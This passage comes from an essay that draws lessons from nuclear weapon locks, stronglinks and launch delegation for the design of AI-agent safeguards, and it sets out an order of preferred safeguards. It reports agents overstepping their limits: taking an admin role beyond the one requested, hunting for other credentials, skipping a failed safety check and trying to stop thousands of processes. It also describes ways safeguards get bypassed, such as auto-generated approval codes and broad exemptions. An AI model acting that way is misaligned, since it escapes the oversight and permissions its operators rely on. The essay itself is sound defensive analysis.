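The change cut the number of people on crew duty by a third. A centre needs a crew at the controls for about 720 hours a month. Under the old schedule, each crew worked five tours with 24 duty hours each, or 120 hours, so a centre needed six crews. With seven or eight 24-hour alerts per crew, four crews could cover the same hours.

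But letting one officer sleep weakened the two-man rule, under which two qualified people had to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. An officer left awake alone might tamper with the equipment. Blair says crews had already been napping on duty for years, in breach of the rule, and the Air Force had ignored the practice. On his account, Rivet Save made an existing workaround official and added equipment to guard against that risk.

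The equipment included a new enabling panel and tamperproof seals, which would show if anyone had interfered with the controls. According to the command history that Blair quotes, the panel would work only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. Anderson and Barnett independently support the date, the new sleeping rule and the staff cut. They describe the seals but not the code, so the explanation for the new panel depends on the command history.

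Press reports from the following decade also describe a working lock. According to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*, crews have to dial in a 16-digit code that only the president or a successor holds. Blair disagreed about who held the codes, saying in his Park Service interview that only the military has them, but in both accounts the launch crews no longer did.

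The timing suggests that the command accepted a working lock because it would then need a third fewer crew members. The old objections still applied, since a crew cut off from its superiors would now be unable to fire. The command had refused to take that risk for about fifteen years. If so, it was willing to weigh the risk against other benefits, even if it had treated the matter as beyond compromise.

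The command needed the lock because it could not openly relax the two-man rule without putting something in its place. If it had been allowed to cut the crews and keep the all-zero code, it would have had no reason to change the panels.

The command also gained more from the change than the officers at the panel did. Craig Manson, a former missileer quoted in the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, was glad to be rid of a forty-hour routine that he had found physically draining. But Anderson and Barnett summarise a 1980 survey that found crew members' attitudes to their schedule and working conditions had become significantly worse, and Nuclear Companion reports that the modification added to their workload. This did not threaten the lock, which the crews could not undo because the code was no longer in the building.

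### Other explanations for the change

Political pressure may have played a part. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to consider the risk of terrorists seizing a launch centre, first in letters and then through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article that called for activating the locks. In his 2004 column, Blair mentioned this article and then wrote "The locks were activated in 1977", which suggests a connection. In 2015 he credited Rivet Save instead. The article probably came too late to start a programme that took effect in July 1977 and required new equipment at the missile bases, but his earlier letters could have contributed. An official history might also leave out pressure from a critic.

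The command could have acted out of both pressure and self-interest. It wanted to relax the two-man rule to save staff, and concern about unauthorised launches may explain why it had to offer a lock in exchange.

Better technology is a weaker explanation, because it may have made the change easier without giving anyone a reason to make it. The Air Force was modernising its launch centres in the 1970s, and Nuclear Companion describes new systems that let crews change a missile's target remotely in 25 minutes, a job that had taken a team visiting the silo 16 to 24 hours. Installing a new panel was presumably easier while the centres were being modernised. But engineers had built coded switches by the early 1960s, and sending a short code inside an order that the crew needed anyway did not require a new communications network.

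The strongest evidence against the operator-benefit explanation is that bombers got similar controls at about the same time. Columbia University dates use controls on both bombers and strategic missiles to 1976 or 1977 and attributes them to growing awareness of the insider threat. Bomber crews had no launch capsule to sleep in, so Rivet Save cannot explain their locks. This passage relies on a private communication from Blair, so it is not independent support, but it does suggest that a wider policy was at work. Rivet Save best explains the timing and form of the change to Minuteman's lock, but it may not explain why the Air Force was adopting such controls at all.

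The military in Europe also resisted locks at first, according to Columbia University, but accepted them because they gave it more freedom. In a crisis, commanders could move weapons out of vulnerable storage sites and disperse them without losing control over their use. The lock again let the operator do something that would have been unsafe without it. Minuteman missiles stayed in their silos, so the crews in Montana and South Dakota did not get this benefit.

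However, the European locks also had a presidential order, a budget and top national priority behind them, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, acceptance was slow. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region had no coded locks, ten years after Wiesner's completion date. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. An operator's interest seems to have made locks acceptable in Europe without making anyone hurry to install them.

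### Questions for a reviewer of an AI safeguard

The same failure is easy to build into an AI system. Suppose a company's coding agent cannot change the customer database until a supervisor supplies a one-time code. The agent's team runs the code generator, and overnight jobs keep stalling because no supervisor is awake. Someone then edits the start-up script to generate a code automatically. Every job now passes the approval step without a supervisor, yet the company's records still show a code for each change. A reviewer should therefore ask who controls the codes, and whether that person is also under pressure to finish the work on time. In the 1977 design, the code came from outside the launch centre and arrived with the order it applied to. Similarly, someone outside the agent's team could issue each code for one named job.

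The reviewer also needs a list of everyone who can disable the safeguard without breaking it. Stevens describes a bomb whose stronglink had to receive a signal before the bomb could arm. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it in Europe had no equipment to send the signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground, as late as possible, but the Air Force used a bypass switch on the bomb's casing, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two safety devices disabled. This required no tampering, because the designers had supplied the switch. The broad approval rules that Claude Code's users wrote bypassed a safeguard in the same way.

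McNamara apparently trusted the Minuteman locks until 2004, and routine testing might not have revealed the problem. In the daily enable test that University of Arkansas Press describes, the crew sent a missile a test code and checked that its decoder moved correctly. Such a test can confirm that a lock works mechanically, but the result would be the same whether or not the crew already had the real code. A more revealing test is to attempt the forbidden action without the code. For the coding agent, a reviewer could log in with an ordinary developer's account, request a change to a copy of the database without supplying the code, and see whether the change goes through.

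Finally, the reviewer should ask what the operator gains by keeping the safeguard on. If the operator gains nothing and would work faster without it, the reviewer should expect someone to find a way around it, the equivalent of setting the launch code to eight zeros. A company can give operators a reason to keep the safeguard on, for example by letting agents run overnight or work on live systems only while the code requirement is in force. That privilege has to end automatically if the requirement lapses. Otherwise, the team can put the line back in the start-up script and keep the overnight runs.

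## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on vigilance

A built-in safeguard works through the system's design, without anyone having to remember or choose to apply it. The Minuteman panels of 1977 were built-in safeguards because they would not enable a missile without a code from outside, however tired or careless the officer on watch was. The two-man rule was a procedural safeguard, which works only if people follow it, so it protected the missiles only while both officers stayed awake.

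A commander can introduce a new rule in an afternoon, and a person can notice a danger that no designer foresaw, as Petrov did in 1983. But a rule depends on people paying attention every time it applies, and attention fades when the danger is rare. A built-in safeguard takes more work at the start and handles exceptions badly, and people still have to install it, maintain it and leave it switched on.

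The surest early protection against an accidental nuclear explosion was to leave the bomb incomplete until the last moment. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes how crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon and inserted it just before use, often in flight. When a bomber crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, its bomb could not have produced a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not in it. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the armed forces no longer had time for assembly, so designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon and relied on electrical switches instead of separation to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

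Those switches were a poor substitute. A small motor turned many of them using the aircraft's 28-volt supply, so a damaged wire carrying 28 volts could arm the bomb as easily as the crew could. Engineers relied on melted solder and charred insulation to keep the bomb safe in a fire. They expected the melting solder to break the circuit, and they built elaborate probability models on that assumption. Plummer and Greenwood call the models fatally flawed because some of their assumptions had no technical basis.

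### How the modern design works

In 1972 Sandia developed a replacement called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. The parts that can set off the weapon sit inside an exclusion region, enclosed by barriers that keep out electrical energy from lightning, short circuits or the aircraft. A barrier that blocked all electrical energy would make the weapon safe but unusable, so the barriers have gateways called stronglinks.

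A stronglink opens only when it receives its own "unique signal", a pattern that typically has 24 steps. If each step were a coin toss, a random signal would match the pattern about once in 17 million attempts. Real faults don't behave like coin tosses, so engineers also check that the pattern does not resemble anything that lightning or static electricity could produce. Most stronglinks lock up after one wrong pattern. Without this lockout, a fault that sent a thousand random patterns a second would hit the right one in about five hours on average.

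In an authorised strike from a bomber, a crew member enters the signal pattern for one stronglink. The weapon does not store this pattern, so its arrival shows that a person intended to arm the bomb. After release, the bomb's sensors detect the expected flight path and send a different pattern to the other stronglink. Power can reach the firing circuits only when both stronglinks have operated.

Suppose instead that the bomber burns on the runway. Loose wires may carry current to the bomb, but the barrier and the closed stronglinks keep it out. Enough heat will destroy any barrier, so the designers also included a weaklink, a part that is necessary for detonation and fails early in an accident. The weaklink is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, which is made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. The capacitor stops working before the fire breaches the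 barrier, so any current that then gets in cannot set off the detonators.

The Department of Defense groups these features under four principles.

| Principle | In an accident | In authorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The barrier keeps stray energy away from the firing circuits | Nothing for the crew to do |
| Incompatibility | The stronglinks do not open for accidental signals | The crew enters the intent signal while arming |
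| Inoperability | The weaklink fails before the barrier does | The weaklink is intact and works normally |
| Independence | One stronglink still holds if the other has a flaw | Both must work, so there is one more part that can fail |

With this approach, engineers do not have to predict the accident. They do need to know that the weaklink will fail before the barrier, which depends on physical properties such as melting points. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Sandia engineer Donnell (2011) calls the aim "assured safety", meaning that the weapon stays safe whether or not its designers considered the particular crash or fire. Donnell argues that testing alone could never establish this level of safety, because destructive tests are too expensive and the possible accidents too varied.

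The early versions did not fully meet this ideal. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the capacitor was not always next to the stronglink, so a local hot spot could defeat the stronglink while the capacitor still worked. Later designs reduced this weakness. One put a small explosive pellet inside the stronglink and moved the pellet into line with the detonator only when the right signal arrived. The pellet also served as the weaklink.

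### Why authorised use suffers so little

The design adds almost no work for the crew, who have to arm the weapon anyway. The unique signal only has to be something an accident cannot produce, so the crew can hold it themselves instead of waiting for a distant commander to release it. A PAL guards against people rather than accidents, so it cannot avoid this delay as easily.

The weaklink interferes very little with the always requirement, because it disables the weapon only in accidents after which the military does not count on using it. Designers of other systems can also ask when the owner would no longer want the system to work, and make it fail under those conditions.

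Stronglinks still have drawbacks. A broken one can leave the weapon unusable, as the W47's safing device did, and Sandia simplified the second generation partly to improve reliability. Some older weapons also had no room for stronglinks in their firing systems, so engineers had to shrink other parts first. The design was therefore much easier to include in a new weapon than to add to one already in service.

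### The Fowler letter and the W69

The physicists Drell, Foster and Townes, who had reviewed the arsenal for the House Armed Services Committee, call the system "relatively simple and inexpensive" in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990). Yet the first weapons with it did not enter the stockpile until 1977, and by the beginning of 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it. The rest did not meet the safety limits that Walske had set in 1968.

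On 15 November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission to warn him about bombs and missiles carried by aircraft. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces the letter. Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to spend long periods in storage bunkers. From the early 1960s the Air Force had instead kept many of them loaded on aircraft, ready to go, which made them more dangerous even though the weapons themselves had not changed. In many incidents, electrical faults had operated the arming switches.

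The letter described shortcomings in every aircraft-delivered weapon then in the stockpile. It recommended retiring seven types or fitting them with two independent safety devices, and replacing the others. The seven included the W69, the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. The W69 had entered service only in 1972, the year Sandia developed the new system.

In March 1979 the Pentagon's James Wade, who chaired the committee linking the Defense and Energy Departments on nuclear weapons, supported better safety and approved upgrades for several bombs and warheads. But he gave first priority to new weapons and put off any decision on the W69, because the Air Force was reviewing its safety and a study was under way on another missile that might replace it. Those were sensible reasons for a short delay, but bombers on alert still carried the W69 eleven years later.

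This warhead worried Drell and colleagues most because a fire or crash involving a loaded bomber could scatter plutonium or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear explosion. Crews practised starting the engines of loaded bombers, and a fire during a drill could reach the missiles. Another aircraft using the same airfield could also crash into a bomber on alert.

Sandia's engineers kept pressing, and Weaver describes a "burned board room" where they showed managers and visiting officials what fire had done to circuits meant to keep weapons safe. Stevens, who led the laboratory's safety department, estimated that about 5,000 people had been briefed by 1990. Robert Peurifoy, who managed weapon design and development during a 39-year career at Sandia (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2019), was one of the most persistent advocates. In 1989 he briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the energy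 secretary, James Watkins. After press reports in May 1990, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, announced on 8 June that SRAM-A would come off the alert bombers.

The Drell panel reported that December and found no technical reason to delay fitting the system to every weapon. It also warned against keeping unsafe weapons in reserve, because the Air Force might load them back onto bombers in a crisis, when crews would be under the greatest stress.

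Several things held the design back. Weaver blames the Pentagon's and the laboratories' reluctance to pay for expensive alterations, and the overconfidence that came from never having had a weapon detonate by accident. The Energy Department's upgrade plan of the late 1970s stretched over eleven years because the factories were busy with new weapons, and production funding problems delayed even its top-priority upgrade by a year. Work on an old weapon was also easy to put off when a replacement was expected, and the replacement could then be late.

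The operators also had little to gain. Rivet Save had let the Air Force run Minuteman with fewer people in return for a working lock, but a safer W69 would have brought its crews no noticeable benefit. A 1975 planning paper, which Sandia reproduces in the same report, tried to appeal to the military's own interests. It argued that another accident could restrict the nuclear force further, since the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air had ended after the accidents at Palomares and at Thule in Greenland, where a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in 1968. The argument was sound, but the benefit was uncertain and in the future, while the cost of new parts was immediate.

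### When a safer explosive costs too much

Stronglinks and weaklinks protect against electrical faults, but they cannot stop a violent impact from setting off the conventional explosive around the plutonium. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to detonate this way. According to the Drell panel, a typical conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200.

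Insensitive explosive makes a weapon heavier and bulkier. It contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a designer needs roughly one and a half times as much for the same effect. An artillery shell has to fit down a barrel 155 millimetres or eight inches wide, which leaves little room for the extra bulk. At the beginning of 1990, only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive explosive.

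The Navy had more choice with the W88, the warhead for its Trident II missile. In 1983 it could have used insensitive explosive by accepting a modest cut in each warhead's explosive power, a range perhaps 10% shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. It kept the conventional explosive because it wanted maximum range with a full load. Officials also judged the safety gain minor, since the Navy handled and deployed its missiles away from the public.

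By 1990 the panel was less comfortable with that judgement. The warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than previously calculated. A less energetic propellant would have been very hard to detonate and would have cut the range by less than 4%. The panel wanted a national review of whether missiles like this were acceptable, though it did not demand an immediate redesign.

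Five years later, Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories, argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) that further redesign was not worth it. He accepted that accidental electrical firing had been a serious problem but considered it solved, because the government was retiring the last weapons without the new system. The main remaining danger was that an accident would scatter plutonium, which would be far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

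Changing the explosive in the W88 alone would have cost more than $3 billion. Mello cited the physicist Ray Kidder's estimate that adding insensitive explosive to a weapon would take about six nuclear tests, and the United States had stopped testing. Without tests, a safer design might be less reliable. Resuming them could encourage other countries to test. Making thousands of new parts would also expose factory workers and their neighbours to plutonium and create more waste. Drell and Peurifoy themselves later opposed untested changes to the nuclear components.

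Mello preferred to keep weapons away from accidents. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush had taken all strategic bombers off alert and moved their weapons into storage. The Navy had also started loading Trident missiles into submarines before attaching the warheads, so dropping a missile at the dock could no longer set off a warhead. These changes were procedural, but they did not require thousands of people to stay vigilant, because a bomber crew's mistake with a fuel line can't endanger bombs that aren't aboard.

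Mello's case is convincing for the W88's explosive, but it has weaknesses. Mello wrote the paper for a campaign group that opposed the laboratories' work, and it relies heavily on assurances from officials, who had also been confident about earlier weapons. In a crisis, a president could put bombs back on aircraft with a single order, but removing the insensitive explosive from a warhead would take much longer. The argument also depends on the electrical safety system already being in place, so it would have been a bad reason to leave the W69 alone in 1974.

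The two upgrades differed so much in cost partly because they changed different parts of the weapon. Engineers could change the electrical safety system without touching the nuclear components, but a new explosive required them to redesign those components and test the result. Developers of AI systems have a similar choice. They can restrict an agent's access to files and networks without altering the model, but if they train the model to behave differently, they have to evaluate it again.

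### Built-in safeguards for AI agents

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is the closest AI counterpart to the exclusion region. The operating system stops the agent from reaching anything outside, whatever the agent reads or decides. As with the warhead, perfect isolation would make the system useless for many jobs, so most of the risk lies in the openings. A sandbox with access to the whole internet lets any data through. One that can reach only a named package library is much tighter, but somebody has to add each new address when the work changes.

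Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do with the systems it reaches. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier flagged the mismatch. If the agent's account could have granted only billing roles, the attempt would have failed even if nothing had flagged it.

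Working out which permissions each job needs takes effort, and permissions that are too tight block legitimate work, which tempts people to grant everything. Limiting an agent's account also offers little protection if the agent can read a file containing an administrator's password. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

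Making an action reversible lets the agent work freely and limits the damage afterwards. Version control can restore files that an agent has damaged, but only if the user saved them there beforehand. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the damage in time, and it does not help once a password has leaked or a file has been published.

Some actions are so harmful that a developer may want to block them every time. Claude Code's hard denies are meant to do this, and companies can add their own. These rules allow no exceptions, but a classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under one, and it missed some of the artificial data leaks in Anthropic's March tests. A network that allows connections only to approved addresses would block any other connection, however well the agent disguised it, but it could not stop a leak through an approved site.

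In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends exemptions that are too broad. For example, a rule that always allows Python, the programming language, lets the agent run any program it writes. Auto mode ignores such rules and sends those commands to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. The user does not have to remember to remove the broad rules, which apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

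| Measure | What enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Operating system and network | Set-up for every new tool or address |
| Narrow permissions | Access controls on each account | Predicting what each job needs |
| Reversible actions | Version control and backups | Storage, and time to find and repair damage |
| Actions always refused | A classifier that has to recognise them | Users must do legitimate exceptions another way |
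| Suspended exemptions | A fixed list, followed by the classifier | Lost shortcuts and more checks |

The sandbox and narrow permissions most resemble a physical barrier, because they work without interpreting anyone's intent. They can still fail through a software flaw or a bad setting, and a capable agent may find an opening that its developers missed, as OpenAI's model did before it broke into Hugging Face. Backups also work without judging intent, though they do not block anything. Hard denies are worded like a barrier, but the classifier still makes a statistical judgement when it applies them. Suspending an exemption is a mechanical step, but the command is then subject to the same kind of judgement.

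Delegation makes it harder for the classifier to judge what the user has agreed to. When an agent hands part of its job to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic runs a check when the agent delegates, while the classifier's input still shows that the task was the agent's idea.

A developer could borrow more directly from the stronglink. Before deleting a live database, the software could require someone to type the database's exact name into a page that the agent cannot reach. Like the intent signal, the name would have to come from a person, and the software would compare two strings of text without interpreting the conversation. A user could still type the name without thinking, especially if the page appeared every day, so this kind of confirmation suits rare actions.

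The stronglink locks after one wrong pattern, while auto mode lets a blocked agent try another route. Allowing another try suits ordinary work, but when an agent tries to delete a customer database, its owner has a stronger reason to stop the whole session after one attempt.

### An order of choice

This history suggests an order in which to consider safeguards for a dangerous action:

1. Remove the ability if the task does not need it.
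2. If the task does need it, make the action reversible.
3. Where the damage would be permanent, block it by design.
4. Use automatic review for actions that no fixed rule can sort.
5. Save human approval for rare decisions that people will actually read.

Removing an unnecessary ability comes first because it doesn't affect the authorised job. Making an action reversible comes before blocking it because a block will sometimes stop legitimate work. Automatic review comes later because it can approve harmful actions and reject legitimate ones. Users have too little attention to check routine commands themselves. A team can apply several of these measures to the same action, and should if the harm is severe.

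A team that applies the order mechanically can choose the wrong safeguard. Removing an ability from an agent doesn't help if users need it every week and get it back by running the agent under an administrator's account. A backup is a poor choice for a hospital system that would take two days to restore. In such cases a block or a human decision may be better, even though it is lower on the list.

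Teams also have to apply the order to systems they already run. The Pentagon put safety into new weapons first and left old ones on alert, and a company could easily do the same by securing new projects while agents on old ones keep broad access. Software is much easier to upgrade than a warhead. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. Tightening the permissions on hundreds of old accounts would take longer, so a company needs a deadline and someone with the budget to do the work.

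### Testing the order on a coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agents attempt 100 dangerous actions over several months. If the company relied only on a classifier that misses 17% of them, about 17 would get through. The following invented figures show what happens if the company deals with some of the attempts earlier.

| Measure | Attempts it deals with | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
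| Remove abilities the jobs do not need | 40 | 60 |
| Keep backups that can undo the damage | 25 | 35 |
| Block permanent harms by design | 20 | 15 |
| Send the rest to the classifier | 12 | 3 |

The company would face about three harmful actions that it could neither prevent nor undo, instead of as many as 17. Even with backups, it would also have 25 incidents to find and repair. The 15 attempts that reach the classifier would probably be harder than average, because fixed rules would already have dealt with the obvious ones. If the classifier missed 70% of them, as it did on the vague requests in AmPermBench, about ten would get through, which is still far fewer than the 70 it would miss out of 100 at that rate.

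Anthropic's incidents are a more realistic test of these safeguards. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Permission to cancel only the user's own jobs would protect colleagues, although the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's jobs. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. It could not have done this if it had been able to stop only the programs it had started. The classifier caught the attempt, but few coding jobs require the power to stop other programs, so the company should not have to depend on a classifier to prevent its misuse.

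When an agent is asked to delete old branches, a suitable safeguard is to make the deletion reversible. The agent may need to delete them from a shared server, so removing that ability would defeat the request. The server could instead keep deleted branches for 30 days in a place the agent cannot alter. If the agent misreads "clean up old branches" and deletes the wrong ones, the team can restore them.

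A deployment tool with a "skip verification" option needs a different safeguard. Anthropic describes an agent that used such an option after a safety check failed. The company could remove the option from the agents' version of the tool and keep it for a small group of engineers. The agent would then have to fix the problem or report that it could not finish.

The order helps less when the job itself is dangerous. Suppose the agent has to change the structure of a live customer database. The company cannot remove its access, but it can limit that access to the tables involved and the hour of the work. The agent can rehearse on a copy, and the company can make a backup that the agent cannot delete. Database permissions can stop the agent from deleting whole tables, and the classifier can check the remaining commands.

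Even then, restoring the backup would lose any orders customers had placed since it was made. Someone who understands the business has to decide whether the change is worth that risk. That person can read one plan that lists the affected tables, the rehearsal's result and the time needed to restore the data, instead of approving 100 separate commands. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, which is some reason to think people would read the plan.

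## Planning for emergencies before they happen

An emergency may leave no time to read a plan carefully. An emergency override is an authorised and recorded way to relax a safeguard when waiting would do more harm. Without one, the people present must either let the harm happen or break the rule, and conscientious people will often break it. They may borrow an administrator's password and then have a reason to hide what they did.

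If an override takes one click and nobody asks about it afterwards, people will use it whenever the normal procedure is slow. Nurses overrode their barcode scanners for about one medicine in ten, mostly because a label would not scan. An override has to be quick in an emergency but too much trouble for routine use. One way to do both is to add the trouble afterwards, for example by requiring a written explanation the next morning.

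### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open if it lets actions go ahead when it breaks or cannot reach a decision, and fails closed if it blocks them. A magnetic lock on an office door should fail open when the power goes off, so that people can escape a fire, but a bank vault should fail closed.

Whether to fail open, letting a waiting action through, or to stop it depends on how likely the action is to be dangerous and how much harm each mistake would do. If p is the probability that the action is dangerous, H is the harm from a dangerous action, and D is the harm from stopping a legitimate one, then letting the action through causes an average harm of pH and stopping it causes (1 − p)D. Failing open is therefore less harmful on average when p is below D ÷ (D + H).

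Suppose a coding agent wants to change a live database. A dangerous change would cost $1 million, and delaying a legitimate one until morning would cost $100. Failing open makes sense only if fewer than about one such change in 10,000 is dangerous. Now suppose an intruder is copying the data, the change would lock the intruder out, and waiting would cost $500,000. Failing open then makes sense as long as fewer than one change in three is dangerous. No fixed setting suits both cases, so a person needs a way to change it.

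The formula leaves out the possibility that an attacker causes the failure. If overloading a classifier lets every action through, an intruder will try to overload it, and p will rise sharply just when the safeguard fails. A safeguard against deliberate attack should therefore usually fail closed, with an override that works through a separate channel.

### Eisenhower's advance delegation

Eisenhower delegated launch authority in advance as an override in case nobody could reach the president. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tried to limit it. The instructions went to a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. Eisenhower objected that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The instructions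 listed the kinds of major attack that would justify a nuclear response, and the authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them.

According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, a commander also had to "make every effort" to consult the president before responding to a Soviet strategic attack, as long as the attempt did not endanger the command itself. The Archive also says that an attack on American forces overseas did not by itself permit an automatic strike on Soviet territory.

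These rules protected the country's ability to retaliate if an attack killed the president or cut communications. They were dangerous because they left so much to a commander's judgement. According to Burr, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have answered a tank invasion with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in a memorandum that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history of American launch authority, quotes the memorandum.

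Kennedy neither renewed the delegation nor revoked it. Blair writes that Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but that Kennedy worried about his standing at the Defense Department if he overruled a general as revered as Eisenhower. The National Security Archive treats his inaction as tacit approval, while Blair calls it ambiguous. By Blair's account, though, General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a nuclear attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. If the delegation had expired when Eisenhower left office, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to renew it.

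President Johnson approved nearly the same instructions in 1964. Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968 all the advisers at a White House meeting urged Johnson to revise these orders. He did, and among other changes he ruled that commanders should answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces. The last formal delegation that Knight-Boyle identifies, which let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, ended in 1992.

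General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The benefits had also shrunk, because better warning and communications made it less likely that a commander would have to act alone.

### Launch votes and a timed veto

Since Rivet Save, the launch order has carried the Minuteman unlock code. The order is about 150 characters long, and Knight-Boyle reports that the command centre could send it within a minute of the president's decision. A crew that receives the order does not have to ask for anything else, but this arrangement depends on the channel staying open and secure.

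According to Blair, Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers could take over the main radio transmitter for launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. Minuteman crews had no such delay, because a surprise attack might destroy their missiles while they waited.

Minuteman crews also vote on a launch by turning their keys. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and if two crews vote to launch, the missiles launch even if the other six officers refuse. If only one crew votes to launch, Blair writes, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes, and the squadron then launches unless another crew vetoes it.

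The timer lets a single surviving crew carry out a genuine order, but it also lets a wrongful vote take effect if no other crew vetoes it. Suppose each of the other four crews has a 90% chance of noticing and vetoing a wrongful vote. If their failures are independent, all four will fail to veto it once in 10,000 times. If a single fault cuts all four off, nobody can veto it. The external unlock code reduces this danger, because a lone crew could not enable the missiles without it.

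### Why submarines got an external code

Submarine crews kept the ability to launch on their own for about twenty years after Minuteman crews lost it. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and nobody was likely to capture one. Instead of locks, the Navy relied on procedures that required several people to take part in a launch. An article published by the Naval Submarine League complained that people who wanted locks on Trident did not understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in its officers.

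The policy changed after the Cold War. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes a review commissioned by Defence Secretary Dick Cheney and chaired by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and guarantee a timely authorised launch, and whether sea-based weapons should have coded control devices. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) then announced a recommendation to fit these devices to all nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, by 1997. Knight-Boyle says the work was completed in 1997, while NTI gives 1996 or 1997.

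The committee's full reasons are not public because much of its report is still classified. According to the unclassified part, the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. That threat was the main reason to let a submarine fire without outside help, so as it declined, the risk of an unauthorised launch probably looked more important. The new devices reduced that risk, but a crew that cannot receive the code can no longer retaliate.

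Britain, which uses the same missile, seems to have chosen differently. According to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*, a British submarine can launch without any external control or input, although only the prime minister may authorise a launch. Britain guarantees only that one submarine is at sea at any time, so it has more to lose if that crew cannot fire.

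### Vetted access for cyber defenders

AI companies have also begun to delegate in advance, by giving approved defenders abilities withheld from everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos is available only to applicants Anthropic has vetted.

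Defenders may need vetted access less often than before. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. Defenders whose work Fable still blocks can apply for vetted access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had three tiers in November 2026.

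| Access | Who can have it | Target wait | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any user | None | Full cyber safeguards |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Two days | Identity check and multi-factor login |
| Red Team | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Two weeks, currently longer | Background checks, controlled devices, up to 75 users |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | None set | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |

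Incident response and malware analysis fall under Defense Access, the quickest tier, so most defenders need only that one. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days under an older version of the programme, but in October 2026 it was aiming for seven.

Several of the conditions could catch a team out in the middle of an attack:

- On most business products, approval does nothing until an administrator assigns the access to the right people. On outside cloud platforms, Mythos arrives about five business days after approval.
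- If a company with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, every group there loses access until the number falls. Adding extra helpers in a hurry could therefore lock out the whole team.
- Access keys for Defense Access last at most seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not accept them at all. A key that someone saved for emergencies will probably not work.
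- A security firm needs separate approval to use the access on a customer's behalf, which takes about a week for each service.
- By default, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires customers to let the company keep their data for 30 days. A victim may not want to share logs that contain stolen passwords.

Even a fully approved team can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic at first restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations.

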